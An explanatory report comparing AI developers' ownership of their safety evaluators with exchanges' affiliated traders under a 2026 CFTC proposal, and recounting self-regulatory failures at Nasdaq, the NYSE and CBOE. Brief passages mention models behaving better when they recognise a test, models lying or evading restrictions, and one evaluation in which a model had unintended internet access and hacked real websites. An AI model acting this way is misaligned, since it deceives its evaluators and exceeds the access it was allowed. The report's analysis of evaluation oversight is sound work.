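# Structural separation between AI developers and the safety evaluators they own

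## Owned evaluators, exchanges and their affiliates

Structural separation means placing two functions under different owners. Governments have sometimes imposed it where one company both carries out an activity and checks it, or both runs a market and trades in it. Functional separation is milder, since one owner keeps both functions but divides their staff, computer systems, premises and reporting lines. Financial regulators have long experience with both. The same choice now arises in artificial intelligence because developers of the most capable ("frontier") models also employ or pay many of the people who test those models for danger, or own the organizations those people work for, and governments, customers and the public often have to rely on the results.

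### What a safety evaluation is

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as empirical work to assess a model's safety, capabilities and risks. Frontier developers run roughly three kinds of evaluation.

A capability test measures what a model can do when evaluators try hard to get the most out of it. In a cybersecurity test, for instance, they might give the model a set of tools and a deliberately vulnerable network, let it work for several hours, and count how often it breaks in. A failure is hard to interpret because the model may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have given it poor instructions or too few attempts.

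An alignment assessment examines whether a model lies, cheats on tasks, evades restrictions or works against the people instructing it. Evaluators often build a simulated workplace, put a temptation or an obstacle in it, and study what the model does over many runs. One persistent problem is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

A safeguard test targets the model's protections, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests and the software that screens conversations. Testers act as attackers and record how much effort it takes to get past these protections and how much useful help they then extract.

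Test results inform decisions about whether to train the model further, let the developer's own staff use it, or release it. Internal use matters because the model may write code and run experiments inside the company, where it can do harm before any customer sees it. Several large developers have published policies that tie protections to levels of capability. For example, a policy might set a threshold at giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. If the tests show that the model is clearly below that threshold, the developer goes ahead with ordinary protections. If the model is above it, or the tests can't settle the question, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, test them, and hold the model back until they work.

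Turning a score into a decision takes judgment at every step. Someone has to decide how many attempts are enough, whether a near miss counts, and whether a repaired safeguard needs a new test. The developer's executives normally make the final decision, and they are also responsible for the launch date.

### Who employs, owns or pays the evaluator

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists the conflict of interest in companies' assessments of their own models among the main problems in deciding who should develop evaluations. It describes four options: government agencies, government working with contractors, third parties funded by grants, and the AI companies themselves. It also notes that the line between developing a test and conducting it is sometimes blurred. This complicates any account of ownership, since an evaluator with no tie to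 an AI developer may still run test software that the developer owns.

The closest tie between a developer and an evaluator is employment. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, consists of employees who test the company's Claude models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic pays them, sets their budget and controls their access to the models.

A developer can also buy an evaluation company. OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software lets businesses attack their own AI systems to find weaknesses. Promptfoo's users included more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. According to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*, the start-up was valued at about $119 million, and its co-founder Michael D'Angelo expected the team to keep working inside Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building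 AI "coworkers". The purchase was subject to closing conditions when OpenAI announced it.

OpenAI described tests of the agents that its customers build, for problems such as data leaks, tool misuse and breaches of company policy. It did not describe Promptfoo as a check on OpenAI's own models before release. The conflict is milder than in the in-house case, but a business deciding whether an agent built on an OpenAI model is safe to deploy would still be relying on OpenAI's own testing software.

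Partial ownership is harder to classify. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and also builds and runs model tests. The shares carry no votes, so Meta has a large financial interest in Scale without an ordinary shareholder's means of directing it.

A contract is the loosest of these ties. Irregular, a security company, sells testing to developers and has run cyberattack tests on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers do not own the firms they hire this way, but they can decline to hire them again.

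An *owned evaluator* is a team or company that the developer employs, owns or controls. An *outside evaluator* is one that the developer does not control, whether or not the developer pays it. *Embedded evaluators* are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. By these definitions, the Frontier Red Team is an owned evaluator and Irregular is an outside one. Promptfoo will become an owned evaluator when the sale closes. Scale AI's classification depends on how much control Meta has over it in practice.

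Ownership is only one source of dependence. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluation independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their findings and publish them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests and continue their work over time. The companies under evaluation, or institutions in a few rich countries, control much of what evaluators need, including computing power and access to the models. An outside evaluator that is free to publish its current findings may therefore be unable to test the next model if the developer withdraws access.

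### Exchanges and the traders on them

An exchange matches orders to buy with orders to sell. Most customers reach it through an intermediary. For shares and other securities, the intermediary is a broker-dealer, a firm that trades for customers (as broker) and for itself (as dealer). Many broker-dealers also publish research on companies whose banking business they would like to win, which gives them their own conflict of interest. For futures and other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a later price or event), the intermediary is a futures commission merchant, or futures broker, which takes customers' orders and holds their money.

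A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, so that others can trade when they wish. On a contract that pays one dollar if some event happens, it might offer to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52. It earns the four-cent gap each time one customer sells to it and another buys from it. But it can lose money if the price moves while it is holding contracts.

An exchange both runs its market and polices it. US law treats it as a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that, under government supervision, writes rules for its members, monitors their conduct and disciplines those who break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the stock exchanges, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises those that list futures and other derivatives.

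The arrangement is easiest to trust when the exchange has no stake in any particular trader, but a growing number of exchanges have one. *CFTC Rule Proposal* (O'Boyle, 2026) gives two examples from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of elections, matches and other events. The company that owns the exchange Kalshi also owns Kalshi Trading, which makes markets on it. Susquehanna International Group owns 45% of the exchange Rothera and makes markets there.

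### The CFTC's proposal

The CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), issued on July 30 and published on August 6, proposes rules for such cases. Exchanges have long had ties to clearinghouses, which settle trades and guarantee payment, but ties to traders are newer, and their growth prompted the proposal. According to Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, recent entrants in prediction markets and crypto derivatives have sought a "full stack" of licenses, with one group holding the exchange, the clearinghouse and the brokers. In 2023, the CFTC's staff asked for public comment on the trend. In 2024, the largest established group, CME, won approval for a futures broker that it owns jointly with another firm. CME continued to examine the finances of brokers that may compete with that one.

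Many exchanges with affiliates had already voluntarily adopted safeguards, including limits on information and promises of equal treatment. The CFTC credits these measures but calls them uneven and notes that an exchange can narrow or drop them at will. The same objection applies to any protection an AI developer voluntarily gives its evaluators.

The CFTC defines an exchange's affiliate as a company that controls the exchange, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, contract or other means. The agency chose this test over a fixed percentage of shares because, it reasoned, pressure and information flow from the ability to give directions. It also asked the public whether the definition should cover stakes that fall short of control. The same question would arise if a developer held a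 non-voting 49% stake in an evaluation company.

The proposal turns on a distinction between affiliates that act for customers and affiliates that trade for themselves. An affiliated broker passes on other people's orders and earns fees. An affiliated trading firm is the other party to the trade, so its gains come from the exchange's remaining users, and the exchange's owner may share in them. The CFTC sees three ways in which this can corrupt the exchange:

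- The exchange sets the terms of trading, including the speed of connections, the fees and which of two equal orders goes first, and any favor on these points turns directly into profit for the affiliate.
- The exchange sees orders and positions that other traders cannot, and a firm trading for itself can turn that knowledge into money at once.
- The exchange has to investigate the affiliate for misconduct and, in the agency's phrase, "discipline the source of its own revenue."

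The CFTC believes that procedures and disclosure can keep the conflict within bounds when the affiliate is a broker, but not when it is a trading firm, because that conflict lies in the exchange's economic position and persists however carefully staff follow the procedures. The agency concedes in a footnote that an affiliated broker can also be a source of revenue, which blurs the distinction, and it asks for data. CME argued for the same distinction in its 2023 comments, calling the risk from affiliates that trade for themselves the "most acute". Its own later venture is a broker, the type of affiliate for which the distinction implies lighter treatment.

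The CFTC counts at least six exchanges that let an affiliate trade for its own account, and warns that this number may change as the market does. Elsewhere it says that approximately eight exchanges have affiliated market makers, but it does not reconcile the two figures. It oversees 27 exchanges of this type.

Some commenters wanted a ban. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued that no safeguard could deal with the conflicts, and the exchange operator Cboe doubted that an exchange needs its own market maker when it can offer incentives to outside ones. The CFTC declined to impose a ban because outside market makers will not commit money to a new market until it has trading, and trading does not start until someone quotes prices. Prediction markets face this problem with every small, short-lived contract they list, and an affiliate may be the only firm willing to quote.

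The agency therefore proposed conditions. For any affiliate that trades or brings in trades:

- The exchange would need procedures that keep its systems, staff and offices apart from the affiliate's, document each conflict and disclose the relationship.

For an affiliated futures broker:

- An independent SRO would examine the broker's finances in place of the exchange.
- The exchange's own examiners would report to its board, a board committee or a compliance officer who answers to one of these.
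- The exchange could not look into the broker's confidential information, or pass it what examiners learn about rivals, except where its regulatory duties require.
- Every futures broker, affiliated or not, could choose as its examiner the National Futures Association, an SRO that runs no market and has no affiliates in it.

For an affiliate that trades for itself:

- The affiliate could trade only as a genuine market maker, quoting on both sides and taking no directional bets beyond what that work requires.
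- The exchange would fill the affiliate's orders last at every price, even those that arrived first.
- Outsiders could join any incentive program on terms no less favorable than the affiliate's.
- A regulatory service provider, an outside body that carries out supervision under contract, would monitor the affiliate's finances, review the exchange's handling of conflicts and certify compliance every year.
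- The exchange would tell customers about the affiliate before they enter orders in each session.

An affiliated trading firm that no longer met its conditions would have to stop trading, but it is unclear how strictly the CFTC could enforce them. O'Boyle finds the ban on directional bets ambiguous. The agency considered a numerical limit on positions but left it out because an honest market maker can also end the day with a lopsided position.

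The CFTC (2026) listed the document in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as a proposed rule, with comments due by October 5, 2026. No final rule appears to have followed. The text may change a good deal before it is final. Davis Polk count 77 numbered questions in it, on options ranging from lighter requirements to outright prohibition. For AI, the document is useful for its reasoning and as a record of which conflicts a regulator thought procedures could handle.

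### Where the AI case differs

On an exchange with an affiliate, the overseer and the overseen typically share an owner. In AI the overseen party owns the overseer.

| | Exchange and affiliated trader | Developer and owned evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | The exchange, acting as an SRO | The evaluator |
| Overseen | The trader | The developer and its models |
| Ownership | A common parent typically controls both | The developer controls the evaluator |
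| Overseer's power | Can investigate and discipline the trader | Can report findings to managers, who decide |
| Reason to be lenient | The exchange's owner shares the trader's profits | The evaluator needs the developer for pay, budget and model access |
| Who bears the cost of leniency | Other traders and their customers | Users, the developer's own staff and the public |

An exchange that is lenient with its affiliate is failing to use a power it has, whereas an owned evaluator mostly lacks such power over its developer. The evaluator can find that a model is dangerous, but the developer decides whether to accept the finding and whether the evaluator gets the next model, the next budget and permission to publish. Rules that only stop an overseer from favoring an affiliate would miss much of this problem. The CFTC's conditions that place examiners outside the control of commercial managers,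 or give the examination to someone else, are more relevant to AI than its conditions on the order in which trades go through.

The contrast is not absolute. Susquehanna is a market maker on Rothera, so it is subject to the rules of an exchange it nearly half owns, much as a developer is tested by an evaluator it owns. Some evaluation companies also resemble exchanges. If a developer's evaluator also tested rival developers' models, it would learn things about those rivals that its owner would like to know, just as CME's examiners see the books of brokers that compete with CME's own.

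## How ownership can bend a safety evaluation

A developer can influence what a safety evaluation concludes without changing any results. Testers make many choices that no rule settles, and those who depend on the developer for pay, computing power or access to the next model have a reason to decide doubtful cases in its favor. They can do this without lying, and they may not notice they are doing it.

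### The testers' choices

A developer that publishes a safety policy normally chooses which harms to test for, and a harm it leaves out gets no threshold and may get no test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of models acting against the people they work for, of AI automating research, and of biological and chemical weapons. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it odd to leave cyberattacks off the core list, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. An evaluator with no tie to Anthropic might have made the same choice, so the omission alone is not evidence of influence.

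Testers then decide how much effort to put into getting the model to complete a dangerous task. Suppose it succeeds in 5% of independent attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with fifty it is about 92%. A tester could honestly report any of these results for the same model. Better tools and clearer instructions also usually raise the score. A tester who stops early therefore tends to report a safer-looking model, and people at the company have little reason to object.

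Finding the full extent of a model's capabilities also takes time, and the developer sets the launch date. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to evaluate it before release. It ran a few tests and otherwise relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR described the result as preliminary.

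The best-known complaints about shortened testing concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had completed the catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o in a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. According to the Post, the leaders had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, a later model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

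That explanation may be partly right. Software can now run tests overnight that once took a team weeks, so the number of days is a poor measure of effort. Automation helps less when testers are still learning what an unfamiliar model can do. It would be more useful to know whether the testers finished their planned tests and whether a bad result on the last day could still have delayed the launch. The party invitations suggest that the leaders did not expect a bad result.

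Testers may rerun a test after a bad result. This is sound practice because scores vary from run to run, but it favors the developer if testers repeat only the bad results. If a model sits exactly on a threshold, each run has an even chance of landing above it. If testers rerun the test only when the score is above the threshold, and keep the second score, the chance that they report a crossing falls from 50% to 25%, even though every score is genuine. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding before the first run which results they will repeat, and by counting all the runs.

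Most outsiders see only the account that the developer publishes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Even when a developer lets outsiders examine confidential material, it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their assessment, so outside evaluators face some of the same pressure as owned ones.

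### Why procedures leave one conflict in place

The CFTC sees conflicts over terms, information and discipline when an exchange has an affiliated trading firm. All three have counterparts in AI, though the first two look rather different.

A developer can set the terms of its own examination, much as an exchange can set trading terms that favor the firm it oversees. The developer decides how long testers have, which version of the model they see and how much computing power they may use.

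An AI evaluator usually knows less than the developer and has to ask it what else there is to examine, whereas the overseer on an exchange knows a great deal and might pass information to the affiliate. Leaks are still a danger in AI evaluation, because a developer that learns the test questions in advance can train its model to pass them without making it any safer.

An exchange can reduce both of these problems with measures that an inspector can check, such as publishing one fee schedule for everybody and logging who opens which files. The conflict of interest in policing the affiliate is harder to fix. Suppose an exchange's investigators work in a separate building, report to the board and have never met the affiliate's traders. One of them notices a pattern of orders that could be manipulation or ordinary trading, and knows that opening a case might cost the exchange's owner money. Closing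 the file breaks no rule and requires no forbidden information, and anyone who reads it later will find only a judgment call. This is why the CFTC takes the view that procedures cannot remove this conflict.

The argument shows that a motive remains, but not how often people act on it. An investigator on a fixed salary may care more about professional reputation than about the parent company's profits. The CFTC would let affiliated trading firms operate under certain conditions, which would make little sense if it thought people always acted on the motive.

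Suspicion can do harm even when the overseer behaves well. Discussing affiliates generally, including brokers, the CFTC reasons that traders who suspect favoritism may go elsewhere or stop trading even if the exchange treats everyone alike, while others may have to stay because they have no viable alternative. Members of the public exposed to a dangerous model are in the same position as the traders who have to stay. They also can't tell a fair evaluation from a slanted one by reading it, so an owned evaluator that does honest work has trouble proving that the work is honest.

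### METR's review of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research is a well-documented example of how much can depend on reading a threshold. If models do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities may grow faster than the company can test and control them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes an early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when two things are true:

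- It observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its public report, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2."

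METR read a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, along with extensive other confidential data, and published its conclusions on November 5 in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold concerns the speed of progress, and a company can reach it well before its models can cause a catastrophe.

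The private version was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

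Anthropic and METR therefore hardly disagreed about the number. The public statement reported the central estimate accurately but left out the doubt about it. Anthropic had said privately that it thought the truth was probably lower. METR argues that an estimate so close to the threshold, with so much uncertainty around it, doesn't support a plain "not yet". The wording of the threshold supports METR's argument, since it covers progress that Anthropic merely expects and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic's own private sentence also comes close to METR's conclusion.

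METR published a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the same day. According to Brinsa, most of the team judged that Anthropic was by then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

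METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, though Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. This evidence can't settle what Anthropic should have written in August, because METR could use data up to late October.

The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company's models now gain 19.7 points a year on some index. That is 1.79 times an earlier pace of 11 points, 1.97 times a pace of 10, and 2.07 times a pace of 9.5, and only the last is over the threshold. METR acknowledged that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the later increase in its own estimate look larger than it was. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained earlier pace as the baseline, which makes the threshold harder to cross than an average would.

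The same model can also look different on different tests. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2, which Anthropic is keeping for internal use, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the combined index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress, a figure he suspects is too low.

Outsiders would have struggled to find any of this themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had changed only in one jump. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.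 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. She goes further than her colleagues' July finding, concluding from the published study and the policy that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic stated in a filing for a share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An owner's interests can favor either a lower or a higher estimate of its progress, since a safety policy gives it a reason to prefer the lower one, while investors may find the higher one attractive. A warning in a filing also protects the company if someone later accuses it of hiding a risk.

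METR (2026) had found a different sort of weakness in May, when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. The argument used a staff survey that METR criticized for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which presumably helped its case but could easily have been a slip. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before research became fully automated.

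METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. With only the February report to go on, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's argument when it released the model was weaker than it needed to be.

### Thresholds that move

A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's August report lists revisions to two thresholds, one for automated research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The new definition for research took effect in July, the last month the report covers, so Anthropic was judging its models against a definition it had just changed. Mowshowitz found the new wording on research harder to parse but acceptable. He worried more about the biological threshold, because it now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves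 out other ways it might help. Anthropic disclosed both revisions near the start of the report, so readers could at least compare the old rules with the new.

OpenAI revised its safety framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3. A new clause allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI did not use the clause to release o3, though the timing looks bad.

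On May 14, 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to that model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic recorded the amendment in its public list of changes to the policy. The amendment didn't change any test results, but it reduced the security that the same result required of the company.

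Developers need to be able to relax their rules because, as Mowshowitz argues, a company that could never loosen a rule would never write a strict one. He would set a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, because people rushing toward a release will find rationalizations. He also expects Anthropic and its rivals to hold back an obviously risky model even if it falls below a threshold, and to find a way around a threshold that a harmless model has crossed. He may well be right, but thresholds fixed in advance were supposed to mean that outsiders didn't have to rely on the developer's good sense.

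### Disagreement, agreement and bias

When an outside evaluator disagrees with a developer, bias is only one possible reason. Competent people can interpret 1.97 differently, and companies make mistakes that have nothing to do with profit. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, with three incidents of hacking real websites. Inattention is enough to explain why the company noticed only during a later review, which events at OpenAI had prompted.

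Developers also publish findings that embarrass them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revealed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These disclosures count against the idea that owned evaluators suppress everything inconvenient, but they can't show how much, if anything, was withheld.

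Agreement between a developer and an outsider is weak evidence of independence for a similar reason. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Reviewers with only the developer's report can find a hole in an argument, but they cannot find a test that the company left out. They may reach the developer's conclusion because they saw the developer's selection of evidence.

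A pattern across many evaluations would be stronger evidence of influence than any single case. Honest errors should fall on both sides of a threshold, so if nearly all the close calls favored the developer, that would suggest influence even if each one was defensible. There are too few cases so far to make this comparison. Journalists and reviewers also picked many of them because something looked wrong, and nobody outside the companies can count the unpublished results.

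## How self-regulatory organizations have failed

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigates self-regulatory organizations as well as traders, so US securities markets have a longer record than AI evaluation does of how overseers with conflicts of interest behave. The SEC has found that some of these organizations ignored evidence of misconduct and that others did not understand it. The organizations normally settled without admitting or denying the findings.

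### The missing odd eighths on Nasdaq

In the early 1990s, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) owned the Nasdaq stock market and was its main regulator. Several market makers competed in each stock by displaying the prices at which they would buy and sell, and most small customers traded at the best displayed price. Regulators counted on this competition to keep the spread between buying and selling prices narrow.

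Nasdaq prices moved in eighths of a dollar. If market makers had no reason to prefer some fractions to others, about half of all quotes should have ended in an odd eighth (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ or ⅞). Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, counted the fractions in quotes for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and compared them with similar stocks on other exchanges. Odd eighths were almost completely missing from 70 of the 100, including Apple. With only quarter-dollar steps, the spread between the best buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at once would lose at least $250, twice the loss at a one-eighth spread.

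Christie and Schultz tested innocent explanations for the missing quotes, for instance that traders favor round fractions because they make bargaining quicker, or that quotes are coarser in stocks that trade less. They found that these explanations did not account for the pattern, which left the possibility that market makers were tacitly colluding.

Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, market makers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting prices in odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that virtually all the market makers in Apple and Microsoft had switched together.

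Some economists still doubted that this was collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributed the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favored market maker who matches the best displayed price. A market maker who will get the orders anyway gains little by quoting a better price. On the other side, Barclay (1997), a consultant to the investors suing the market makers, found much wider spreads where market makers avoided odd eighths (*Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*).

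The SEC went beyond the public quotes, subpoenaing thousands of hours of recorded telephone calls and taking testimony from traders. In its 1996 report on the NASD, the SEC found that market makers followed a convention of quoting only in quarters when their own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart. Some enforced it by making harassing calls to violators or refusing to trade with them. On Instinet, a private system whose prices the public did not see, the same market makers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks, which is hard to reconcile with an innocent preference for quarters. Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found an explicit agreement among all the market makers.

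The NASD had known of the practice for years. At a June 1990 meeting of its Trading Committee, one member described the convention as an "ethic", and two others said that anyone who tried to narrow a spread would get telephone calls. The committee left the matter to a traders' association. In June 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's management a memo describing the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting market makers who competed on price. The NASD did not investigate. When Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD issued public denials and paid for research to discredit the study.

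Market makers held most of the seats on the committees that ran Nasdaq and decided whether to bring disciplinary cases. NASD managers asked member firms to rate individual examiners. Market makers disliked some small firms' heavy use of an automatic system for small orders, and the NASD enforced that system's rules energetically. It set up a telephone line for reporting violations and ran special "sweep" examinations. But a customer whose market maker refused to honor a displayed price had to complain in writing and might wait months for a decision.

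The SEC censured the NASD in August 1996 but did not fine it. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and staff, stop letting its members' committees decide whether to bring charges, and set up an internal audit staff reporting to its board. It had already put regulation and the running of Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries, but it still owned both.

Two economists using public data forced action four years after the Trading Committee's discussion. Anyone with the same quotes could repeat their count, but outsiders have no comparable record of a developer's internal safety tests.

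### Four thousand alerts in New York

At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a trader responsible for keeping the market in it orderly. If one customer wanted to buy and another wanted to sell, the specialist was supposed to match them and stay out of the trade. Suppose the two could have traded at $20.03. A specialist who instead bought from the seller at $20.00 and sold to the buyer at $20.05 would make five cents a share at the customers' expense. This is called interpositioning. In the related practice of trading ahead, the specialist took one customer's place in the match, and that customer got a worse price.

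According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc.* (2005), specialists at all seven firms on the exchange did these things between 1999 and 2003, costing customers more than $158 million. The NYSE was responsible for policing them but missed most of this conduct until late 2002.

Trading ahead of a customer's order was a violation no matter how briefly the order had been waiting, but the exchange's software raised an alert only after the order had been visible for 90 seconds, later reduced to 60. The software also ignored cases in which the specialist's quoted spread was below 6.25 cents. That threshold made sense when prices moved in sixteenths of a dollar, but the exchange kept it for nearly a year and a half after switching to cents. For most of the period, analysts generally looked at one randomly chosen day a month for each firm. These choices allowed staff to report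 honestly that they had found little, as can happen when an AI capability test ends too early.

Even so, the software produced close to 4,000 alerts from 1999 through 2002. Analysts and their managers believed that about three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed were probably violations, but they referred only about 200 for investigation. The investigators usually asked the firm to explain the trade and accepted its answer that it was an accident, even though trading ahead took several more keystrokes than matching the two customers' orders.

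In those four years, they sent no case of either kind to the enforcement division. The exchange issued 24 fines for the two practices, totaling about $17,500. It fined one firm in 1996 for 28 instances of trading ahead, cautioned it in 1998 for another 24, and fined it $1,000 in 1999 for 30 more.

The exchange had been warned repeatedly. In 1996 its internal auditors recommended reviewing a week of trading instead of a day. The surveillance department agreed, but didn't make the change until June 2002. In 1999 the auditors also criticized the 90-second delay. That same year, after a separate scandal involving floor brokers, the SEC ordered the exchange to improve its supervision of everyone on the trading floor, including specialists.

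The NYSE eventually uncovered the scale of the problem on its own. After finding extensive interpositioning by one specialist in June 2002, it examined three months of trading in all its stocks and found that the practice was widespread. The specialist firms later gave up the $158 million and paid $90 million in penalties.

The SEC censured the NYSE in April 2005 but did not seek a fine, partly because the exchange set aside $20 million for an outside auditor to review its regulatory work every two years until 2011. The exchange also created a chief regulatory officer who reported to the board instead of management. On the day of the censure, the SEC brought a case against several individual specialists. The judge eventually found that they had broken exchange rules but cleared them of fraud. Intent may therefore have been harder to prove than the extra keystrokes suggest, but the exchange's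 investigators had hardly tried to prove it.

### Taking a member's side

The Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) helped a member that the SEC was investigating. The case concerned short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. Under SEC rules, the seller's firm generally had to deliver the shares within three days, or buy or borrow replacements before trading opened on the fourth. After CBOE moved enforcement of this rule to a different department in 2008, it took no action against any firm as a result of its surveillance or the complaints it received.

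The SEC (2013) found that CBOE's investigators had received no formal training in the rule and that the exchange had not made sure they had read it. In February 2009, CBOE received a complaint about trading in a customer's account at a member firm. The assigned staff did not know how to tell whether a delivery had failed, and they closed the case later that year.

The SEC opened its own investigation of the firm in December 2009. CBOE failed to hand over information promptly. It also supplied material for the firm's written defense to the SEC and edited the draft, and some of what it contributed was inaccurate and misleading. Misunderstanding a delivery deadline could lead an untrained investigator to close a case by mistake, but it doesn't explain why CBOE edited the firm's defense.

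In June 2013 CBOE agreed to pay $6 million, the first financial penalty on an exchange for failures in its regulatory oversight. It reorganized its regulatory division, made training compulsory and increased the budget. The SEC had already censured CBOE in 1989 for failing to enforce its rules and had told it to address potential conflicts of interest.

The Direct Edge case concerned how an exchange company treated its own customers. Direct Edge ran two stock exchanges, EDGA and EDGX. One of their order types, or standard instructions for handling a trade, was "price sliding", which moves an order to a different price when displaying it at the original one would conflict with the best price on another exchange. Hedgeweek's *SEC charges Direct Edge exchanges failing properly describe order types* reported that the published rules described one version of price sliding, but the exchanges ran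 three. The rules therefore did not fully explain where an order would stand in the queue or at what price it could trade.

The SEC's enforcement director, quoted by Courthouse News, said the exchanges gave information about order types only to some members. These included high-frequency trading firms that had advised on how the orders should work.

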